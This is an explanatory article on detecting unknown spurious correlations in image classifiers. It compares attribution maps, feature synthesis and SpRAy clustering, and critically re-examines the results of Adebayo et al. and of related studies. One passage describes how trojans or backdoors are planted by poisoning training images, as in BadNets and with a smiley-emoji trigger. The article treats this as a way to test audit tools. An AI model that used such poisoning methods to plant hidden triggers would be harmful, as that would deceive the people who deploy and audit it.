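# Feature synthesis and attribution maps as ways to find unknown spurious correlations in image classifiers

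## What is an unknown spurious correlation, and what do the two kinds of tool show?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit a large set of labelled examples, and the network can learn any pattern that improves the fit, including one that has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who works on detecting knee arthritis from X-rays. She receives a finished ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) that a hospital is about to deploy. The model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and she doesn't know this.

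Measuring accuracy will probably not help her. If her test X-rays come from the same place as the training X-rays, the tag is equally useful in both sets, and the model scores well. So she has to look at how the model reaches its answers, and researchers have proposed two kinds of tool for that. An *attribution map*, or saliency map, scores each pixel or region of one image for its influence on the model's output. *Feature synthesis* builds a new image, or a patch to paste into images, that pushes the model towards an output the user chooses.

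### Spurious correlations and cues

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two variables move together by coincidence or because a third variable drives both, rather than because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. The survey identified four other grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a hospital tag is irrelevant to arthritis, but a model that uses the tag may still do well on new patients from the same hospitals.

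Adebayo and colleagues use the first ground, relevance. They define a *spurious correlation* as a link between an input feature and a label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The feature itself (a tag, a stripe, a blurred background) is the *cue*. They add that judging whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. Neither kind of tool can make that judgment, so at best a tool shows the cue to someone with the expertise to make it.

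It is not mysterious that networks pick up such cues. Standard training minimises the average error over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers. Whether the network gets $y_i$ from the bone or from the tag makes no difference to this sum. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain, when cue and label go together strongly and the cue is the easier of the two things to learn, training favours the cue. The errors then fall on the images where cue and label part ways, and if there are few of those, the average hides them.

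Something like the engineer's situation has happened with real hospital data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a rule that used only the hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. Networks could also identify the hospital system almost without error, for instance on 99.95% of the NIH images. They had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token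 that technicians place on the patient at the edge of the picture.

Zech and colleagues computed their heat maps to see which regions identified the hospital, not which regions counted towards pneumonia, and they state that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the differences between hospitals. Their evidence is therefore a little less direct than Ye and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as a case of pneumonia networks relying on the token instead of the disease.

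Some spurious correlations are harder to identify than a metal token. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans, with surprising accuracy and no medical basis. Nobody would have thought to put the patterns those models used on a checklist.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

Nobody knows for certain what the right explanation is for a model like that, so any inspection tool is hard to grade. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ran into this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* when they tried to evaluate attribution maps. No empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artefacts from altering the images, a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method. In one of their examples, a map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly gives weight to pixels on the leaf.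 We can't tell from the map alone whether the network really uses the leaf or the map is wrong.

Sundararajan and colleagues responded by deriving their method from axioms. Other researchers deliberately train a model to have a known flaw, so they know the right answer before they try the tool. Adebayo and colleagues do this by altering the training images of a single class without changing the labels. For example, they paste a hospital tag onto all the hand X-rays of pre-puberty children in a dataset, then train as usual. To confirm that the model relies on the tag, they add it to images that lack it and count how often the prediction changes to "pre-puberty". For comparison, they also keep a *reference model* that does not depend on the tag.

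Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, plant *trojans*, also called backdoors. A trojan is a planted association between a specific feature, the *trigger*, and an unexpected output, the *target class*. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the method to a 2017 attack named BadNets, in which the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the network. For one trojan, Casper and colleagues add a smiley emoji to only one in every 3,000 images, and the network learns to classify images with the emoji as "bullfrog". For another, they leave the pixels unchanged and relabel photographs that already contain a fork as "cicada".

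The tagged hand X-rays keep their correct labels, while the trojaned photographs are given wrong ones. In both cases, a feature pushes the model towards one class for no good reason, so the term "target class" can be used for a cue as well as for a trigger.

NIST reports that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, which supports using trojans as stand-ins for spurious correlations that arose by accident. However, Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be particularly strongly learned associations, so a tool that recovers one might still miss a weaker natural cue. They treat the rediscovery of trojans as one source of evidence about a tool and say explicitly that it is not a sufficient measure of the tool's value.

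### Two senses of "unknown"

A cue can be unknown to the engineer in two ways, and they make very different demands on a tool.

The cue may be missing from every image she has. Suppose the tagged X-rays used in training came from one hospital, and her own images come from another hospital that uses no tags. All her images are then *cue-free images*. A tool that works by examining them can reveal the model's dependence on tags only if that dependence causes something visibly odd in how the model processes an image without one.

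Or the cue may be present in the images, but she does not recognise it as a problem. Someone who reads X-rays every day may stop noticing the tags and markers that often appear on them. A slight background blur is worse, since she may not see it at all. In these cases the tool can work from images that contain the cue, but it still has to get her to look at the right spot and find it suspicious.

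Both cases differ from the one in which a colleague has warned her about the tags and she only needs to confirm a hypothesis. Adebayo and colleagues argue that many published successes of explanation methods are of this easier kind, because the researchers already knew or suspected the cue. Casper and colleagues focus on cues missing from the dataset. They argue that a tool that needs a dataset can describe the model's behaviour only on features the dataset contains, and that someone who already has the relevant images might do as well by simply checking the model's answers on them.

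### Attribution maps

An attribution map depends on three things: a model, one image and one output class. Change any of them and the map changes. The oldest version for deep image networks comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and its logic starts from a linear model. If the score of class $c$ for an image $x$ were simply $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the size of each weight in $w_c$ would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

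$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The *input gradient* map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for colour images, the largest value over the three channels). A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, produces the whole map.

Tiny changes are not always the ones that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map would give the input no credit, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line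 from the baseline to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, as it should. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With a black baseline, however, a pixel that is black in the image has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets a score of zero even if the model's output depends on it, so a cue made of black pixels would not show up.

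*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses *occlusion*, which slides a grey square across the picture and records the probability the network assigns to the correct class at each position. This needs no derivatives. Where the probability drops, the square is covering something the network uses. In the paper's example of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face makes the network predict "tennis ball".

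The engineer supplies the model, an image and a class, and she gets a heat map that shows only where the influential pixels are. According to Adebayo and colleagues, practitioners inspect such maps one image at a time and form a hypothesis from what they see. To catch the tag this way, she has to pick an image that contains it, or notice something wrong in the map of an image that doesn't. She also has to ask for the map of the target class, without knowing which class that is. One knee dataset they use has 1,656 test images and five grades of arthritis, which makes 8,280 possible maps.

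### Feature synthesis

The second kind of tool goes back to work that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues published in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a large image classifier in the same paper as their gradient maps, and it uses the same derivative. Instead of computing the derivative once at the user's image, they start from a blank image and change the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the class score, while the network's weights stay fixed. The result does not belong to any particular photograph; it depicts what the network associates with the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the general objective as

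$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the response the user wants to produce. In a search for a trigger, it is typically the score of the suspected target class, $S_c(x)$, but it can also be the activation of a single neuron or a whole layer. Maximising such a response is usually called *feature visualization*. The penalty $R(x)$ expresses an *image prior*, a preference for some kinds of image over others. Simonyan and colleagues used $R(x) = \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, which discourages extreme pixel values.

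The penalty may look like a technicality, but the method is of little use to a human without some such constraint. Nguyen and colleagues show what happens when they maximise the "bell pepper" score with no prior: the network confidently reports a bell pepper, and a person sees high-frequency noise. There are far more images that excite a network than images that mean anything to people, and an unconstrained search tends to land among the former. One answer is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures. A stronger one is to search only among the outputs of a generator $G$, a second network that turns a short list of numbers $h$ into a realistic picture:

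$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The price is that the search can return only what the generator is able to draw.

For triggers that occupy a small part of a picture, the thing to optimise can be a patch $p$ instead of a full image. The search then looks for the patch that raises the target score on average when the program pastes it into many different pictures $x$ at random positions $t$:

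$$p^* = \arg\max_p \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\, S_c\big(\mathrm{paste}(p, x, t)\big) - R(p)\Big)$$

The background pictures can be any ordinary images. None has to contain the trigger, which is the main attraction of synthesis when the cue is missing from the available images. The engineer needs a prior, a target class, and access to the model's gradients, but not the training set. If she doesn't suspect a particular class, she can run the search for all five grades.

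The picture the engineer gets back may be strange and hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that people often struggle to put synthesised features into words, and that even when a patch plainly resembles, say, a letter, the model may be responding to some other pattern in it that a person does not notice. The engineer also has to separate features the model should not rely on from those it should, because maximising the arthritis score of a model that has properly learned about arthritis should produce narrowed joints and bone spurs. If she thinks she sees a tag, she can check by pasting a real one onto untagged X-rays and seeing whether the grade changes.

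## Do attribution maps reveal a planted cue that the user does not know about?

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps can reveal a spurious cue that the user does not know about. They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. In each task they planted a cue in the images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands or the grade 2 knees. The cue was an "MGH" hospital tag, a pattern of paired vertical stripes, or a Gaussian blur over the background. They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible.

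Before trying any maps, they had to establish which models really depended on a cue. For this they defined a *spurious score*. Take cue-free images $x$ that the model $f$ does not already assign to the target class $j$, add the cue $c$ to each (written $x \oplus c$), and count how often the prediction becomes $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues. A reference model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The researchers trained five models of each kind from different random starting weights and averaged the results. As Adebayo and colleagues note, the score tests for only the three planted cues, so a reference model may still rely on another spurious correlation in the data. It may also respond slightly to the tag, since the threshold allows the tag to flip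 almost a tenth of the predictions.

The researchers tested four kinds of map: the input gradient, integrated gradients, *SmoothGrad* and *guided backpropagation*. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps from 50 noisy copies of the image, which removes some of the speckle. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive signals travel back through the active units. The researchers chose these four because they ranked high in an earlier test with planted cues, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020).

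### Four comparisons between maps

All the measures in the 2022 study compare one map with another, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two maps $a$ and $b$, the standard formula in a small window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The program averages this over all windows. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. Adebayo and colleagues use a rule of thumb: 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

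Write $E_f(x)$ for the map that a method produces for model $f$ and image $x$. Let $g$ be the ideal map, which puts all the weight on the cue and none anywhere else. The four measures are then:

- K-SSD (known spurious signal detection): $\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{flawed}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\, g\big)$. A high value means that the map marks the cue when the user looks at an image that contains it.
- CCM (cause for concern): $\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{flawed}}(x_{\text{free}}),\, E_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{free}})\big)$. This compares the two models on a cue-free image. If the value is high, the flawed model's map looks normal and is unlikely to alert anyone.
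- FAM (false alarm): $\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\, E_{\text{flawed}}(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$. If this is high, a sound model gets much the same map as a flawed one when the cue is in the picture.
- FAM-GT: $\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\, g\big)$. A high value means that the map marks the cue although the model does not rely on it.

For the hand X-rays, the results were as follows.

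| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

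Start with the tag. K-SSD is moderate to high for all four methods, so an engineer who already suspects the tag can get some confirmation from a tagged X-ray and the map of the pre-puberty class. (Casper and colleagues later ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trojan's trigger, which is a similar case.)

The confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the maps also mark the tag in models that ignore it. For the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map is 0.65 in the flawed model and 0.56 in the reference model, and only the difference of 0.09 reflects the flaw. Integrated gradients separates the two models better, with 0.67 against 0.46. On the dog breeds, the gradient scores slightly higher for the reference model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). An engineer who sees a tag highlighted in such a map therefore learns very little about whether her model uses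 it.

Some of the similarity may also come from the index itself. The index is exactly 1 wherever both maps are black, and the ideal map for a small tag is black nearly everywhere. That would raise both K-SSD and FAM-GT, so the difference between them is a safer guide than either one alone.

Other explanation methods produce related false alarms. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) examines LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. On synthetic data, including images, their explanations tended to justify the output after the fact rather than show how the input produced it, and spurious correlations made this worse.

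With the blur, even a user who knows the cue gets little help. K-SSD for the plain gradient falls from 0.65 to 0.21, and guided backpropagation goes from the best score, 0.81, to the worst, 0.13. Part of the fall could again come from the ideal map, which is bright over most of the picture when the background is blurred, while gradient maps tend to be sparse. Without a FAM-GT row for the blur, it is hard to tell how much. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) modified datasets so that the correct attribution was known, and also found several deficiencies in saliency maps. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the methods in that test also failed on artefacts that people cannot easily see.

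The appendix to the 2022 paper has a second table for the blur. In it, the flawed model's maps score between 0.49 (integrated gradients) and 0.92 (guided backpropagation) on what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict with the first table. Some entries in that group of tables exactly match entries from an unrelated comparison in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, and may be left over from a draft. The lower figures are the ones that fit the written conclusions.

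### What a low CCM can and cannot show

CCM applies when the engineer's own X-rays have no tags. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag or stripe. The results for guided backpropagation fit this conclusion, since its CCM for the tag is 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks. A plausible reason is that guided-backpropagation maps depend so little on the network's upper layers that they look similar for almost any two models. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and these maps hardly changed.

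For the other three methods, CCM for the tag is between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely above it by the paper's own rule of thumb. The flawed model's maps look quite different from the reference model's. If a high CCM means "no warning", it seems odd to count a low one as a failure to warn too. CCM for the blur is even lower, 0.24 to 0.29 for these methods on the hand X-rays, so taken literally, the maps would give a better warning of the blur than of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues write that the finding "reverses" for the blur, but then conclude that all the methods struggle with it on every measure.

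The paper also concludes that the maps are more likely to raise false alarms than to warn of a defect, because FAM is usually higher than CCM. A high FAM does support the claim about false alarms. But a low CCM is the better result for a method, so the gap isn't evidence that the method is bad at warning of defects.

The conclusion may nevertheless be right, because a low CCM is not evidence of a warning either. Two networks that start from different random weights will produce somewhat different maps for the same image even if both are sound. To interpret a CCM of 0.37, one would need the same figure for two reference models,

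$$\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{\text{ref}_1}(x_{\text{free}}),\, E_{\text{ref}_2}(x_{\text{free}})\big)$$

The flawed model would stand out if this baseline were 0.8, but not if it were also 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues could have computed the baseline, since they had five reference models of each kind, but they don't report one.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) gives an idea of how low the baseline might be. It compares the maps of two separately trained networks with the same architecture. SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, a region-based method. SmoothGrad's CCM for the tagged hands is 0.39, more than twice its SSIM for those two ordinary networks. If that baseline applied here, an engineer looking at SmoothGrad maps would have no reason to single out the flawed model. It may well not apply, since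 the images and the network are different.

SSIM also depends heavily on how grainy the maps are. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected size of the index is smallest when one map is uncorrelated noise, and so warns against using low similarity to rank methods. A method can therefore get a low CCM just because its maps are noisy. Smoothing has the opposite effect. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares networks with different training sets and reports that smoothing makes their gradient maps more similar to each other, and likewise their integrated-gradient maps, even though the networks themselves haven't changed.

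So CCM works in one direction at best. A value near 1 would be a reason to think that a method gives no warning, while a low value leaves the matter open. And the engineer has no reference model to compare with. She has a single map of a hand or a knee and has to decide whether it looks wrong. (Methods that pool maps over many images, such as those in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), would give her more to go on.)

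### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They argued that the older measures are hard to interpret and that scores for different types of explanation can't be compared. Their alternative tests whether a second network, given one explanation, can classify the model behind it as flawed or not.

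For each cue they trained 100 flawed and 100 reference models from different starting weights. They drew maps from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they tested it on new images and on the remaining 30 models of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is guessing. They derive it from information theory: with an ideal classifier, the loss (in bits) would be

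$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_{\text{flawed}},\, P_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of explanations from each group and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

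This does repair the missing baseline. The classifier meets many reference models, which differ among themselves, and it can beat 0.5 on new models only if the flawed ones differ in some consistent further way. The datasets are toys, however: dSprites, which has simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which has rendered solids. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image, and the maps came from integrated gradients. On cue-free images the results were:

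| Dataset and cue | Accuracy, images of the target class | Accuracy, images of other classes | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.837 | 0.590 | 0.877 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.828 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.810 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 1.00 | 0.984 | 0.846 |

CCM is high in every row, which under the original interpretation means the maps would not raise concern. Yet on 3dshapes the classifier separates flawed from sound models almost perfectly, using maps of images that neither contain the cue nor belong to the target class. So even in the direction where CCM seemed usable, it measures only how similar the two sets of maps look, not whether they carry the same information.

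Cardozo and colleagues also computed CCM for artificial heat maps. It was 0.996 for pure random noise, slightly higher than the 0.991 for an idealised method that marks the cue perfectly. The classifier did distinguish the two cases, with an overall accuracy of 0.512 for noise and 0.823 for the idealised method. The CCM for noise is surprisingly high, since Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.00023 between two random images. The difference is probably due to scaling. If all the values in two maps are tiny compared with $c_1$ and $c_2$, these constants dominate the formula and SSIM approaches 1 whatever the maps contain. In that case, the SSIM figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

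The reply does not overturn the 2022 finding as it applies to people. The classifier trains on maps from 140 models, labeled with the correct answers, and all the flawed models have the same cue as those in the test. An engineer could build such a classifier only if she already had a cue in mind to plant. Cardozo and colleagues did no test with people, and they say the cue-free 3dshapes maps contain no obvious signal that a person could use. They do show, at least on toy images, that learning a cue changes how a network processes images without it, and that the change reaches the attribution maps. A cue-free map can therefore be informative, although the engineer still can't read it.

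### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same comparisons on two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* (they used TCAV) starts from example images of a concept that the user has chosen, such as the wrist or the tag. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these examples from other images, then measures how strongly a class score responds to a move in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the cue was on the list of concepts. The researchers found no significant difference between flawed and reference models when the list had only clinical concepts, so the user has to think of the cue herself. Finding concepts automatically through image segmentation didn't solve this, because it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the other cues. *Training-point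 ranking* lists the training images that most affect the model's loss on a given test image. According to Adebayo and colleagues, it can expose the tag if the user happens to choose a tagged test image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too. A newer example suggests that the test image doesn't have to contain the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network misclassified a sheep as a cow. The test image did not contain the planted red patch, so an ordinary attribution map could not show it, but a pixel-level map of the most influential *training* image did. This method needs the training data, which an engineer who receives a finished model may not have.

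### What people did with the explanations

In the second half of the 2022 study, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly chose one group to warn explicitly about possible spurious cues and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, training-point rankings, or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The medians were:

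| Explanation | Reference model, no warning | Reference model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that with one, only TCAV led people to reject the flawed model. The table supports this if "effective" means that the typical participant rejects the model. The only median below 3, the middle of the scale, is the 2 for TCAV with a warning.

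The explanations may have had some effect on the people without a warning. In the control group, the median for the flawed model was 4, the same as for the reference model. With SmoothGrad and with TCAV it was 3, one point below the reference model, and both figures have an asterisk. With training-point rankings it was also 3, but so was the median for the reference model, so those participants may have been more sceptical in general.

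The asterisks mark statistical significance, most likely from a comparison of means with the control group, since the control row has none. SmoothGrad has an asterisk for the reference model without a warning, but its median there is 4, the same as the control group's, so the table doesn't show which group was more favourable. The asterisks also don't compare a flawed model with a reference model under the same explanation, which would show whether people can tell the two apart. The drop from 4 to 3 with SmoothGrad is suggestive, but the paper reports no test of it.

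The warning did not change the SmoothGrad medians, which are 4 and 3 with or without it. This result fits poorly with the paper's main message that explanations can identify a visible cue as long as the user knows about it in advance. That message is defensible for the map comparisons, but the study provides no evidence that knowing about the cue was enough for people using the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues do not report whether the participants saw images that contained the cue. If they did, the study tested whether people recognise a visible cue as a problem. If they didn't, it tested whether people notice something odd in maps of cue-free images, which is much harder and is the task that CCM simulates. The participants probably did see the cue, but this is an inference from the 2020 study. Adebayo and colleagues follow that study's design, and its appendix mentions that the flawed model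 was also tested on images with the cue.

In that earlier study, by contrast, the maps did emphasise the background. Adebayo and colleagues placed all the birds in a bird-or-dog dataset in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone. For images with these backgrounds, the researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, although two scored below 0.1. The range rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 with a relaxed version of the ideal map. That version is weighted by the model's own attribution for the empty background, so some of the agreement comes from how the map was made.

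They then showed 54 people a ten-breed dog classifier that had learned to associate each breed with its own background, such as beagles with a canyon and pugs with a highway. The model's median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. For each kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the model, and the researchers concluded that people were unsure about it and did not reject it as firmly as models with other defects. A model trained on wrong labels, for example, got medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because people could see that its predictions were wrong.

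The description of the instructions covers the dog breeds and the interface but mentions no warning about backgrounds. If there was no warning, people who hadn't been told about the cue gave the flawed model a median rating of 2 with SmoothGrad maps, lower than either SmoothGrad group in 2022. This could be because a whole background is much larger than a tag, and every breed had one. It could also be because the 2020 participants came from a university mailing list and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The 2020 study had no control group without maps, so we can't tell how much of the suspicion came from the maps, though the reasons participants gave suggest that the maps contributed.

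If the 2022 participants also saw the cue, neither study showed people maps of cue-free images. The only evidence about such maps then comes from a similarity measure without a baseline and a classifier that had far more information than any user would have.

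## Does pooling attribution maps over many images reveal an unknown cue?

The 2022 study tested maps that people read one at a time, and a supporter of attribution maps could say that this way of reading is at fault. A bright corner in one X-ray's map looks like noise, but it is hard to dismiss when it appears in 200 maps. A program can also sort through the engineer's 8,280 maps far more easily than she can. The best-known method for pooling maps is *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It groups the maps of a whole dataset so that a person has only a few groups to inspect.

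### How SpRAy groups maps

SpRAy uses maps from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP works backwards from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, then unit $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Each unit's relevance thus goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and the pixel scores add up to the output score. The analysis then takes five steps:

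1. Compute the LRP map of every image in one class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20×20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link similar maps. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of map $j$ or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used $k = \log n$.
4. Estimate the number of groups. Let $W$ be the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually share a few links, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue, for example, suggests four groups. (The 2019 experiments used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)
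5. Assign each map to a group by clustering the eigenvectors, and show the groups to a person.

The program can run once per class, so the user doesn't have to pick an image or suspect a particular cue or class. She still needs images that contain the cue, and she has to judge whether the pattern in a group is legitimate.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane padding

SpRAy's most famous example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a photographer's tag, usually at the bottom left. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. Its average precision on horses was 80.45%, close to a deep network's 81.60%, so the test scores did not reveal the problem. But when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture,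 the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a sports car picture, it predicted "horse".

SpRAy sorted this classifier's horse maps into four groups. One showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and two contained tagged pictures, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape. The deep network's maps of the same pictures formed one main group, as did the raw pictures. So the tag groups appeared only for the model that relied on the tag. This is encouraging because the gradient maps in the 2022 study marked the tag even in models that did not use it.

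Nobody had planted the horse tag, and SpRAy was given no information about it, but the people who read SpRAy's output in 2019 already knew of it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had reported it from a single LRP map, in which almost all the relevance lay in the bottom-left corner. An average over many horse maps then confirmed the finding. If anything, the original discovery is a success for single-image maps, because one map of a tagged picture exposed a cue that users of the benchmark had missed for almost a decade.

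The aeroplane class offers better evidence for pooling. The deep network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found clearly separate groups among the aeroplane maps, and one of them showed that the network was using the strips. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Although the researchers had created this cue themselves, they didn't know about it and had missed it when they earlier inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

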